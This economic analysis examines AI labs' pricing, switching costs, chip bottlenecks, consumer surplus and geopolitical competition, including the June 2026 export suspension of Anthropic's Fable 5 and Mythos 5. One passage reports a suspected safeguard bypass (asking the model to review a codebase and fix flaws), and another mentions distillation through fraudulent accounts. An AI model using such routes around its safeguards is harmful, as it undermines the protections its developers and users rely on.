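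When DeepSeek published its R1 model in 2025, it tested how much training on a stronger model's outputs helps. It trained one copy of an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters by trial and error and another on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. The copy trained on R1's examples solved 73 percent of the problems from a difficult mathematics competition, compared with 47 percent for the other copy. Because R1 was its own model, DeepSeek had full access to the reasoning as well as the answers, whereas a rival's customers often don't get the full reasoning.

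In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Labs can respond by blocking accounts and hiding their models' reasoning, but they can't completely stop distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, without also withholding answers from paying customers.

A company that distills a rival's model still needs computing power, a good base model and engineers who know what to ask. It also can't start until the rival's model is available. Distillation therefore helps followers catch up more than it helps them overtake.

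### Falling prices and growing bills

Competition has already made language models much cheaper for customers. The OECD finds that the quality-adjusted price of using them fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026, or by about half each year. Over the same period, the number of developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 to 47, and the number of available models rose from 22 to 453.

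The OECD also tracks which models offer the lowest price for a given quality. Eight developers have such a model, up from two developers three years earlier, and a model typically keeps this position for only a few months. The market is still highly concentrated, but its leaders change often.

Prices fall even faster for a fixed level of capability. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions had fallen about 40-fold a year, with yearly declines on other tests ranging from 9-fold to 900-fold. This measure tracks the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score, but most buyers move on to better, more expensive models. A lab earns almost nothing today from the abilities that impressed customers two years ago, so it has to keep selling something new, as General Electric did with light bulbs.

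Lower prices per token don't always mean lower bills. AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, use far more tokens than a chatbot that answers one question. If the price falls by 80 percent and an agent uses 30 times as many tokens, the customer pays six times as much. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (June 2026) reported a consultant's account of a client that accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month.

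Token prices also exaggerate how much cheaper Chinese models are. In May 2026, according to Garicano and Saa-Requejo, a million tokens of output cost $25 from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.15 from MiniMax M2.5, the most used Chinese model. CAISI compared the cost of completing the same tests with DeepSeek V4 and with GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller and cheaper American model. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of the seven tests, and its cost ranged from 53 percent below GPT-5.4 mini's to 41 percent above it. American labs can evidently compete on price with models of similar ability.

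### Can the labs hold on to their customers?

Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue that AI labs can't lock in customers, that chip suppliers control the bottleneck, and that the scarce input is the ability to put AI to work. They expect cheap open-weight models to limit what the labs can charge.

Some customers have switched providers. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in the number of business customers in April 2026, according to data from the payments company Ramp. 金融界 reports that OpenAI then cut the price of its latest model to win businesses back, and that its business sales doubled in the third quarter. In a consumer survey described in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), 86 percent of respondents had used ChatGPT in the past month and 77 percent had used Gemini, so most must have used both, though their choice of a main assistant was more concentrated.

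Anthropic's results are harder to reconcile with the thesis. In May it expected second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion and an operating profit of $559 million, but revenue reached $11.6 billion and operating profit $974 million. The number of businesses spending more than $100,000 a year with it rose from 950 in September 2025 to 11,900 in the October 2026 filing. Its revenue per dollar spent on computing rose from less than 70 cents in the last quarter of 2025 to more than $2 in the second quarter of 2026. Fierce price competition should have made that improvement difficult.

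PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, attributes this to switching costs. Programmers have built Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, into the systems that test and release their software and into their procedures for complying with regulations, so replacing it would take much more than changing a setting. PitchBook estimates that a lead on benchmarks loses half its value in six to twelve months, whereas switching costs persist.

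Anthropic's growth alone doesn't show that its customers are tied to it, since most of its large customers are new and a company can pay for the best model each month and still be free to switch. It would be stronger evidence if customers stayed after a rival offered an equally good model for less. Garicano and Saa-Requejo underestimated businesses' willingness to pay for frontier models, and for now many will clearly pay far more for one than for an open-weight model. But these businesses may be paying for quality that rivals will soon match.

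### The bottleneck in chips and computing

The evidence since May supports Garicano and Saa-Requejo's second thesis much better. Nvidia doubled its revenue in a year and kept more than half of it as net profit. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. Anthropic's extra $5 billion for short-term computing in the third quarter was several times its second-quarter operating profit.

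Labs have responded by reserving capacity years ahead. By the end of September 2026, Anthropic had committed to spend about $895 billion on computing and infrastructure, half of it by the end of 2030, according to MarketWatch. Tully found that in seven contracts worth $630 billion, 70 percent of the value could not be cancelled. These contracts protect Anthropic against shortages and make it harder for newcomers to find capacity. They also move risk from suppliers to Anthropic, which must pay even if its customers leave.

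The suppliers may not all keep their share. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, and Anthropic has begun buying chips directly as well as renting them through a cloud company. The OECD's figure of 90 percent for Nvidia's share of graphics processors dates from 2023. Shortages also raise profits only temporarily. Chip factories take years to build, so a slowdown in orders could leave the industry with too much capacity, as has happened repeatedly to makers of memory chips.

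### Is putting AI to work the hard part?

Garicano and Saa-Requejo support their third thesis with the example of a tax authority that uses AI to look for fraud. Existing models can compare declarations and point out anomalies, but officials still have to justify every adverse decision in law and defend it on appeal, and a smarter model helps only a little with that. Garicano and Saa-Requejo also cite the 2026 Stanford AI Index, which found that AI agents were still deployed in only a single-digit percentage of activity in nearly all business functions.

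Spending on frontier models has grown rapidly since May, which is evidence against a strong version of this thesis, at least in software. A programmer can quickly check whether code works, and a firm can adopt a coding agent without changing much else. The tax authority is probably more typical of the rest of the economy.

Firms that reorganise well may lose their extra profit to competitors, and AI could speed this up. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that advanced AI will favour central control and larger firms. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that people on the spot should make decisions because they have knowledge that nobody can send to headquarters, such as a café manager's knowledge of the neighbourhood's tastes. AI can turn more of this knowledge into data and process more data than any human manager.

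In their model, a headquarters and two local managers invest effort in a business, and who owns the assets affects how hard each of them tries. Let λ be how many times more productive a manager's extra effort is when headquarters directs both sites together instead of one. Let α be the part of that one-site productivity that the manager could achieve alone. If local knowledge can be transferred, central ownership is certain to be better when

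$$\lambda > 1 + 3\alpha$$

In the model, if a manager could achieve 20 percent alone, central ownership is better whenever coordination makes effort more than 1.6 times as productive. Local ownership is better if local knowledge can't be transferred, so the argument depends on whether AI can absorb what experienced employees know. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early evidence largely consistent with their view, but industries were becoming more concentrated before advanced AI existed.

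If AI can learn how a good hospital runs its wards, a hospital chain could apply the method at all its sites. The AI supplier might also charge for the method, unless its contracts forbid it to learn from customers' data.

### Why the labs might keep more

The labs' high fixed costs could eventually reduce the competition that now keeps prices low. Suppose AI labs together earn $100 billion a year after the cost of running their models, and each has to spend $25 billion a year to stay at the frontier. The market can then support four equal labs, which would each break even. If the cost of staying at the frontier doubles, only two can survive, and two labs can avoid a price war more easily than four. Open-weight models would still limit their prices, but less if they fell further behind.

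The OECD also lists data from users among the factors that could make a lead in AI models last. This effect is most likely in coding, where tests show immediately whether the model's work was good.

A lab can protect its lead by keeping its best models to itself, since nobody can distil answers they never see. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to its Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). All the estimates of the imitation lag compare released models, so they exclude models that labs use only internally. The OECD warns that selective access could also favour large companies in cloud computing, cybersecurity and finance. But a withheld model earns nothing from ordinary customers, and a lab with large computing bills can't hold back its best model for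 long unless it is valuable inside the company.

It would be most valuable there if it sped up AI research. On Epoch AI's index, the four-month lag in May corresponded to 8 points, or about 2 points a month. If AI doubled the pace of research everywhere and imitators stayed four months behind, the gap would grow to 16 points. Imitators would still catch up in four months, but customers would notice a bigger difference in the meantime, and the leader could charge more for it. If only the leader had enough computing power to benefit, the lag would also lengthen. But imitators would have their own AI researchers, so faster research doesn't guarantee a permanent lead.

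These arguments are stronger than they were in early 2026, when no major lab had reported a profitable quarter. They are still more about the future than the present, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has made an operating profit over a full year.

### What users say AI is worth to them

Most people pay nothing for chatbots, so company revenue leaves out much of the value they get. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) estimated this consumer surplus. In March 2026 they asked American adults who use generative AI whether they would give up all such tools for one month in exchange for a sum of money. Each person was offered one sum, chosen at random from seven between $1 and $500. The final sample had 1,908 people.

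The share of people who refuse each sum traces out a demand curve. The average value of a month's access is the area under it, up to the highest offer:

$$\text{average value} = \int_0^{500} (\text{share of users who refuse } p)\,dp$$

This came to $124.50, compared with $98 in July 2025. With 115.33 million users aged 18 to 64, the yearly surplus is

$$\$124.50 \times 115.33 \text{ million} \times 12 \approx \$172 \text{ billion}$$

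The figure for July 2025 was $116 billion, and Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* gives a newer estimate of $183 billion for July 2026. All of the increase since March came from additional users, because the average value per user fell slightly. Better models therefore did not make AI more valuable to the average user in those months, which fits the third thesis. The fall may also be survey noise, or later adopters may value AI less.

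The value users place on AI varies very widely around the average. The median user in March would have given up AI for a month for about $11. If a curve of the form that Brynjolfsson and colleagues fitted is matched to their median and average, about 70 percent of the average comes from the part above $100. That curve also implies that nearly 18 percent of users would refuse $500, although they report that only 12 percent did. The total therefore depends heavily on a minority of enthusiasts and on the shape assumed for the top of the curve. The calculation also excludes any value above $500, which lowers the total.

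None of the respondents had to give up AI, so some may have answered carelessly. About half also use AI for work and may have counted the trouble that losing it would cause with their employer. The survey is better evidence that the surplus is large and growing than of its exact size.

### Surplus and revenue in the same year

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare their American surplus for 2026 with $14.2 billion of consumer revenue worldwide in 2025, which they treat as an upper limit for the United States. An earlier calculation by two of them, Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson, uses the same country and the same year for both. For the United States in 2024, they put consumer surplus at $97 billion and the generative AI revenue of OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google at about $7 billion, as Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes them. The companies' share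 of the combined amount is

$$\frac{7}{97 + 7} \approx 6.7\%$$

and users get the other 93 percent. Most of the revenue goes on computing and staff, so the companies' share of the net gain was smaller than 6.7 percent and may have been negative.

The estimated surplus for 2024 is probably too high. In his slides, Collis multiplies 82.3 million users by $98 a month, the same average as in the July 2025 survey. But users probably valued AI less in 2024 than in mid-2025, since a small survey in December 2024 found a median value of 52 cents, compared with about $3 in July 2025. If the true average for 2024 was half of $98, the companies' share would be 13 percent.

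The ratio has probably changed since then, because the labs' revenue has grown much faster than the surplus. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion, an annual rate of $108 billion. If half of that came from the United States, that $54 billion would be 23 percent of the total when added to the $183 billion surplus. The true share could be higher, because this estimate leaves out Google and Microsoft, or lower, because most of the revenue comes from businesses, whose gains the survey doesn't count.

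Investors also fund part of what users receive. OpenAI spends more than $2 for every dollar it earns, partly on training future models and partly on serving free users. To break even, it could limit free use, raise prices or show more advertising. It began showing advertisements in February 2026, and by August expected them to bring in $1 billion a year, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026).

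The survey asked about giving up all AI tools at once, so how much of the surplus the labs could collect depends on competition. Someone who would want $100 a month to give up every chatbot might give up ChatGPT for nothing if Gemini is free and almost as good. A single surviving lab could charge that person up to about $100 a month, while several similar labs would have to compete for them.

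## How states and blocs compete for the gains from AI

If competition between AI labs passes most of the value on to users, a country gains mainly by using AI well, wherever the labs are. Governments still compete for labs, chips and data centres, partly for the profits and partly because whoever controls them can cut others off. In June 2026 the US government took a leading American model off the market within hours. But stopping a company's sales doesn't bring a country more income. To get that income, governments still rely mostly on older tools such as taxes and shareholdings.

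### Where the computing power, money and users are

The United States had about 74 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in May 2025, according to a paper by the Council of Economic Advisers. The paper ends with a section praising the administration's policies, called "The Trump Revolution", but its figures mostly come from outside researchers. The 74 percent figure is uncertain because the underlying dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity. Chinese developers had trained almost all their models on American hardware.

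Newer figures show that the United States has a large lead in money, a smaller one in models, and none in researchers or electricity. The first two rows of the table come from Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), and the last two come from the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners*.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $286 billion | $12.4 billion |
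| Notable AI models, 2025 | 59 | 35 |
| Share of top AI researchers working for its organisations | 32% | 37% |
| Electricity generation | 1 | about 2 |

The investment figures exaggerate the American lead over China because they leave out much of what the Chinese state spends. The Council of Economic Advisers cites an estimate of $56 billion in Chinese public spending on AI in 2025. Including it reduces the American lead from 23:1 to about 4:1. The European Union is much further behind. Between 2013 and 2024, its members together attracted about $50 billion of private AI investment, compared with more than $470 billion in the United States.

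AI use is spread more widely. Microsoft estimated that 16.3 percent of people in the countries it studied used generative AI in the second half of 2025. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that the United Arab Emirates and Singapore were among the leaders, and the United States came 24th. Middle-income countries accounted for half of the world's use in 2024, but low-income countries accounted for less than 1 percent, partly because many people there lack electricity.

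These counts give equal weight to someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe and someone who uses one all day at work. When the European Central Bank surveyed more than 5,000 firms in late 2025, only 7 percent said they used AI significantly, while 27 percent did not use it at all. Firms most often named a lack of AI skills as the main barrier, which fits Ding's emphasis on skill infrastructure.

### Valuing the time that AI saves

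Fan and Nguyen (2026), in *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, try to put a value on use in each country. They rely on five samples of about a million conversations each with Anthropic's Claude, taken between January 2025 and February 2026. The last three samples also record the user's country. Anthropic's software matches each conversation to a task in an American catalogue of occupations, and Claude estimates how long the task would take with and without AI. The labour cost saved is then

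$$\text{labour cost saved} = \sum_{\text{tasks}} \text{conversations} \times \text{hours saved} \times \text{hourly wage}$$

Fan and Nguyen assume that people have 200 million conversations with Claude a week and that Claude has a quarter of the market, which implies 800 million a week across all AI models. The task of modifying existing software accounts for 4.3 percent of these, or about 34 million a week. If each saves 3.24 hours, valued at an American programmer's wage of $50.89 an hour, the savings come to $5.6 billion a week, or $293 billion a year.

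Using each country's own wages, the total for 86 countries is $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4 percent of their combined GDP. Fan and Nguyen give a range of $1.6 trillion to $6.1 trillion around a central estimate of $2.9 trillion. The range depends on the number of conversations and Claude's market share. Scaled to $2.7 trillion, it would be about $1.4 trillion to $5.6 trillion.

Even the low end may be too high. The central figure implies that a conversation saves about $65 of labour. The average user would then save about $3,000 a month, if Claude has the 18.9 million monthly users that Fan and Nguyen assume. The American users whom Brynjolfsson and colleagues surveyed in March 2026 wanted an average of only $124.50 to give up all AI tools for a month. The survey did not count value above $500, and employers may receive much of the benefit. But people also ask AI to do things they would never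 have spent three hours on or paid anyone to do, and the method counts those hours at the full wage.

The differences between countries depend less on these assumptions. The savings equal 4.2 percent of GDP in high-income countries, about 0.6 percent in middle-income countries and 0.1 percent in low-income countries. High wages alone don't explain the gap, because they also raise GDP.

Within countries, the time AI saves goes mainly to well-paid occupations. Fan and Nguyen measure this with an index that is 0 when each occupation's share of the time saved matches its share of employment, and approaches 1 when the best-paid occupations get everything. The index is 0.49 in the United States, where professionals are 23 percent of workers and account for 84 percent of the time saved. It is 0.84 in India and 0.98 in Tanzania. Professional occupations employ fewer than 5 percent of Tanzanian workers,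 so most people there gain little directly from AI.

The index probably exaggerates concentration in countries with few users. To protect privacy, Anthropic withholds a task when too few people in a country have used Claude for it, so rarer uses disappear from the data. In 20 of the 81 countries that appear in all three country-level samples, all the remaining conversations belonged to a single occupational group.

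The index fell in 43 of the 81 countries between November 2025 and February 2026, as use spread into education, sales and office work. It fell faster where English is an official language. Fan and Nguyen suggest that models have more information about the laws, schools and businesses of these countries because the documents are in English. The difference is only about 0.004 points every three months, far too little to close the gap between Tanzania and the United States.

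All these results come from Anthropic's website. The company doesn't operate in China, and the samples exclude business use through direct connections to its models. Claude has also attracted more programmers than its rivals, so a fall in concentration may partly reflect new kinds of customers. The study measures where people save time, but not who keeps the money. For example, a firm in Nairobi may save a day's work and pay part of the benefit to a lab in San Francisco.

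### Taxes, shareholdings and purchases

A government can try to raise its country's gain from AI by increasing its firms' rents, the gains to its workers and users, or the taxes that foreigners bear, or by reducing what the country pays abroad.

The United States taxes corporate profits at 21 percent. Most of the tax moves money between Americans, but it also falls on foreigners who own shares in American companies. A law of July 2025 postpones much of the revenue by letting companies deduct the whole cost of data centre equipment in the year they buy it. A company that earns $100 billion before the cost of equipment and spends $80 billion on equipment that lasts five years pays $4.2 billion in tax that year. If it had to spread the deduction evenly over the five years, it would pay $17.6 billion. The company pays more tax later, provided it is still making profits.

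Countries that import AI have less to tax, because AI labs book most of their profits elsewhere. Britain has charged some large digital companies 2 percent of their British revenue since 2020, but it designed the tax for search engines, social media and online marketplaces. Canada dropped a similar tax in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. A country that depends on trade with the United States may therefore be unable to use such a tax, even if it would in theory increase the country's gains from AI.

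The US government has also charged for permission to export. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15 percent of their revenue from certain chips sold to China. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its more powerful H200 chip there if the government received 25 percent. If Nvidia can't raise its Chinese prices, the US gains little from the charge, because the money only moves from Nvidia's shareholders to the US Treasury.

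A state that owns part of a company gets a direct share of its profit. In August 2025 the US government took about 10 percent of the chip maker Intel, mostly in exchange for subsidies it had already awarded. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up an AI company, Humain, with a $10 billion venture fund.

A state can also own shares in foreign companies. Norway's sovereign wealth fund held about 1.3 percent of Nvidia at the end of 2024. If it has kept that stake, its share of Nvidia's latest quarterly profit is about $850 million, or $150 per Norwegian. If Americans owned all of Nvidia, its profit for the quarter would come to about $190 per American. A small, rich country can collect rents from AI without hosting any of the industry, as long as it buys the shares before their price reflects those rents.

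As a customer, a state can bargain for lower prices or favour suppliers that do what it wants. California obtained a 50 percent discount on Claude for state agencies and local governments, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan recommends that federal agencies contract only with developers whose models are free of "top-down ideological bias". In a trade deal, the European Union committed to buying $40 billion of American AI chips, which supports the rents American firms earn and adds to Europe's payments abroad.

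### Export controls on chips

Governments that restrict chip exports give up some profit in the hope of a gain relative to their rivals. The US government restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules in October 2023 and December 2024. Nvidia loses customers, but Chinese labs have less computing power to help them catch up.

The policy has since moved back and forth. In 2025 the US government required a licence for the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for China under the earlier rules, and then reversed the decision. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing H200 sales to China case by case instead of refusing them by default.

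Unlike Britain's bans on machine exports, American rules also cover some equipment that foreign companies make with American technology. But the American rules give Chinese firms a reason to buy from Chinese suppliers. Huawei designs the best-known Chinese alternatives to Nvidia's chips. Its main chip manufacturer, SMIC, can't buy ASML's most advanced machines, so it has difficulty producing such chips cheaply and in large numbers. If the controls last long enough for China to solve this problem, they will have sheltered its chip makers much as Napoleon's blockade sheltered French cotton spinners. If China doesn't solve it, the controls will keep costing Nvidia sales but may preserve the American lead.

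### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government applied export controls to AI models themselves. Anthropic had two versions of its newest model. The public could use Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, and selected organisations could use Mythos 5, which had some of those safeguards removed. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that early in June Anthropic announced it was extending Mythos access to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries.

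On June 12, the U.S. government ordered Anthropic by letter to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone worldwide. Its older models stayed available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order the first known American export control on a particular frontier model.

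The US government's letter ordering Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 model cited national security but gave no details. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it believed the government had learned of a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic said the method was to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that this had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic complied but argued that recalling models on such grounds would halt almost all new releases across the industry.

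The government may have had other reasons. Wired reported that it was also worried about Mythos access for SK Telecom, a South Korean company that officials accused of having ties to China. Relations between the government and Anthropic were already poor. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" because it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare.

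On June 26 the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On June 30 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, and to let the government test new frontier models before release (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It also promised to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to score how serious a bypass is. The government had meanwhile restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and it later lifted those limits too.

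The episode shows that the US government can immediately stop an American lab from selling its best product, with little explanation. British customs officers had to search ships for machine parts, but a lab that runs its models on its own servers can cut off every foreign user itself. The order would have done little to restrict an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

The suspension of Anthropic's models shows much less about who earns the gains from AI. The government gained a say in future releases but no share of Anthropic's income. American users lost the models along with foreigners, so for two weeks the order reduced the gains of both. The suspension covered the last 18 days of the second quarter, in which Anthropic still earned more than it had forecast in May. A year-long ban might have moved customers and profits to other companies or countries, but this one was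 too short to show how many customers would leave.

The episode made access to frontier AI less dependable for foreign governments. Winter-Levy calls it a stark reminder that this access depends on the whims of the US government. In the last days of June, more than a hundred American organisations had Mythos 5 while their foreign competitors did not. If models become more useful for research or defence, a longer period of unequal access could give American firms a real advantage.

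### Pax Silica and China's alternative

The United States also tries to organise its partners into a bloc. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a partnership to secure the supply of minerals, chips, computing power and AI models. The partnership had 24 signatories by September 2026, including Japan and South Korea. The European Union joined in late June, after France initially objected. Some members make chip equipment or materials, while others, such as Qatar, invest in data centres.

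The Council of Economic Advisers points out that Pax Silica's early members grew by an average of 2.5 percent between late 2022 and the third quarter of 2025, compared with 1.1 percent for the G7 group of rich democracies. The partnership did not yet exist in that period, so the comparison shows only that the United States recruited some fast-growing countries.

Even if a bloc controls the whole AI supply chain, from lithography machines to models, its members still have to divide the rents. Europe, Japan and South Korea supply equipment and memory chips that American companies need, and in turn depend on American processors, models and cloud services.

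Members of Pax Silica may also have to give up other partnerships. Brookings describes a draft US State Department letter, which Reuters reported in August, that would tell countries they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with America's. The likely target was the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 founding members. Kazakhstan had joined both. The draft doesn't name China, so it could also apply to an independent project among America's allies. Reuters could not establish whether the State Department would send the letter.

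China offers other countries open-weight models that cost very little to use. These models earn China little rent directly, but they let Chinese firms avoid paying American labs and hold down those labs' prices elsewhere. Countries that build on Chinese models may also adopt Chinese standards and buy other Chinese technology, though nobody has yet measured how much income this brings.

China may gain more from using AI in its factories than from selling AI models. It accounted for 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, and its current five-year plan puts AI-powered robotics at the centre of its industrial strategy. If the returns from AI come mainly from manufacturing, China can give its models away and still gain a great deal.

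### Europe's computing plans

The European Union wants more computing power of its own. On July 30, 2026, the European Commission invited bids to build up to seven "gigafactories", or large AI data centres. The EU and national governments would contribute up to €10 billion and hope to attract at least €20 billion from private investors. The total is about $35 billion, or 5 percent of what five American companies expect to invest in 2026 alone.

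Owning data centres would protect Europe against some disruptions but not against a ban on chip exports. Much of the money would also go abroad. If half of the €30 billion went on Nvidia hardware, Nvidia would make about €8 billion in profit at the 56 percent margin it earned across its business in its latest quarter. That is nearly as much as the entire public contribution. Europe would have to recover that money through cheaper or more reliable computing for its own firms.

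Japan's Noetra project also depends on a US supplier. It is developing models for robots and factories and has 44 investors, including large Japanese companies and a bank, but it plans to train the models on about 27,500 Nvidia processors. Brookings argues that Europe, Japan and South Korea should pool such efforts and concentrate on hospitals, power grids, railways and similar systems. Buyers in these sectors may care more about which country's laws apply to a supplier than about its price. Under the proposal, governments would commit in advance to buy the results, much as the US Defense Department once did with electronic components.

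This would give the new suppliers a market, but hospitals and taxpayers would be worse off if the products were inferior or more expensive. Brookings estimates that the effort would cost several hundred billion dollars, while the most plausible European and national funding would provide tens of billions.

### A shared open model

A more ambitious proposal is for middle powers to build an advanced model together. Middle powers are countries such as Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Several of them already support what Goldman (2026), in *Cohere's European push highlights the rise of AI's middle powers*, describes as alternatives to American and Chinese technology. In a memo published by the Paris Peace Forum, research groups in Canada and Europe argue that a coalition could still afford to train a frontier model but that latecomers risk lasting weakness. Taylor and Tan (2025),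 in *Public AI is the new multilateralism*, compare the idea to Airbus, which European governments created to compete with Boeing. They point to Apertus, an open model from Switzerland. Labs and cloud providers in several countries pooled computing power to support it.

After the June suspension, Mozilla's president also argued for an open-source approach led by middle powers, according to TechNews' *拒絕 AI 壟斷，中等強國組「開源聯盟」奪回全球科技主權* (2026). Everyone could download an open-source model, so no government could switch it off. Countries would also share the basic work instead of each paying for it separately. In the Arab News version of their article, Taylor and Tan say members could move up to 70 percent of their spending on initial training to adapting and distributing models.

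Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, raised several objections on the 80,000 Hours podcast while the June suspension was in force. If the coalition works independently and stays four months behind the leaders, it will spend almost as much as they do and never have the best product. If it saves money by learning from the leaders' models, it depends on access to them, and labs may start to keep their best models private. The United States would probably object too. American labs would have only four months to sell each advance before a free alternative appeared, and any dangerous capability would reach everyone after the same delay.

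The project also has to compete with existing models. As long as Chinese open-weight models stay close to the frontier, countries can adapt them at little cost. Ukraine chose to build its national model on Google's open-weight Gemma, according to a report from the Tony Blair Institute, which favours adapting models over chasing the frontier. If open-weight models fall far behind, a shared model would probably fall behind too. The project is therefore mainly useful as insurance in case Chinese and American companies stop releasing open models, or governments no longer trust those models for sensitive work.

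### Leicht's view of the middle powers' options

Leicht thinks that middle powers would be fully secure only with a frontier model of their own, but that they probably won't build one. He estimates that it would cost the European Union, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea about $500 billion in total over four years. They could afford this, since it is roughly 0.4 percent of their combined GDP each year. But he expects the cost to rise by at least $100 billion if they wait six months, because chips will become scarcer and the leaders will move further ahead.

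Besides money, the coalition would need about 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, by his rough guess, and the US government could block the sale. It would also need American coding agents, at least at first, because AI labs now do much of their programming with them. Europe could threaten to withhold ASML's machines, but the United States could respond with tariffs or by sharing less intelligence. Countries on good terms with Washington, such as Britain, Japan and South Korea, would be tempted to stay out of the coalition.

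He therefore prefers a bargain he calls compute for access. A country offers an American lab a site where it can quickly build a large data centre, perhaps a gigawatt of capacity within one to two years. In return, the lab guarantees that customers there can buy the same models at the same time as Americans. The deal should be with the lab rather than the US government, which might use it as leverage in unrelated disputes. If the government later tried to restrict access, the lab would have a commercial reason to lobby against it.

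The June episode casts doubt on that protection. Anthropic had strong reasons to keep its foreign customers but could not. Leicht answers that commercial access was never unequal, because Americans lost Fable 5 too, and that a government worried about security is unlikely to leave a model on sale to every American firm. Access was equal for Fable but not for Mythos, which the government restored to American organisations first. Leicht accepts that access to the most sensitive models would require shared security standards as well as data centres.

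Access alone wouldn't make a country rich. Leicht also wants middle powers to own assets that AI needs to be useful, such as factories that can test a model's designs, measure the results and send the data back. He would have governments screen foreign takeovers of the firms that own them, since the owners may sell before they know what the assets are worth. Governments would also compensate workers who lose out and make it easier to change jobs. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) likewise argue that middle powers can lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. In Teece's terms, these countries would own the complementary assets while others developed the innovation.

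The economist Cristina Caffarra argues in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026) that American companies would capture Europe further if it offered them permits, energy subsidies and tax breaks in exchange for access, and tied its industry to their models. The risk depends largely on whether contracts let a lab learn from a factory's data, and on how easily the factory can switch to another model.

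The blogger guywj objects for a different reason in *The Future's Not Set*, arguing that Leicht makes independence demand so much that his argument risks becoming a case for doing nothing. Leicht says he would change his mind and want the coalition to build its own frontier model if the United States blocked compute-for-access deals or stopped sending chips even to allied data centres, and if voters and finance ministers were willing to pay.

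## Models of one country, bloc or company pulling ahead

Countries that rely on buying access to frontier AI are betting that the leader won't get too far ahead of them. Economists and AI researchers have modelled what could happen if it does. In some models, a single country or even a single company eventually produces most of the world's output, while in others rich countries as a group pull ahead of poor ones. The result depends mostly on how quickly others can copy the leader, which the modellers assume rather than estimate. The most dramatic results also require AI and robots that can do nearly all jobs, including physical ones.

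### Britain without trading partners

The Industrial Revolution gives some idea of how much a leading country depends on its trading partners. In *Made in America?*, Clark, O'Rourke and Taylor (2008) simulated a Britain that had its new machines but almost nobody to trade with. Their model divides the world into Britain, North America (including the Caribbean) and everywhere else. Each region uses its own land, labour and capital to produce goods such as cotton cloth, iron and food. They fitted the model to data for the 1760s and the 1850s, then shrank the other regions to a twentieth of their size, first separately and then together. The table shows how much lower British living standards would have been (the 1760s figures are for England only).

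| Region almost removed | 1760s | 1850s |
|---|---|---|
| North America | less than 2% | 1.6% to 3.6% |
| Everywhere else | 1.7% | more than 10% |
| Both | less than 4% | more than 27% |

In the 1760s England still imported cotton cloth from India. By the 1850s Britain's cotton industry sold about 60 percent of its output abroad, and the country's much larger population needed imported food and raw materials. Without either region, cotton output would have fallen by almost three fifths and real wages by more than a third.

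British income per person actually rose by 45 percent between the two periods. Clark and colleagues calculate that without trade it would have risen by only 5 percent, which matches a loss of just over 27 percent in the 1850s:

$$1.45 \times (1 - 0.275) \approx 1.05$$

This compares a Britain without trade in the 1850s with an England that traded in the 1760s. If England had lacked trade from the start, it would have begun up to 4 percent poorer, and its income would have grown by about 9 percent, still far less than 45 percent.

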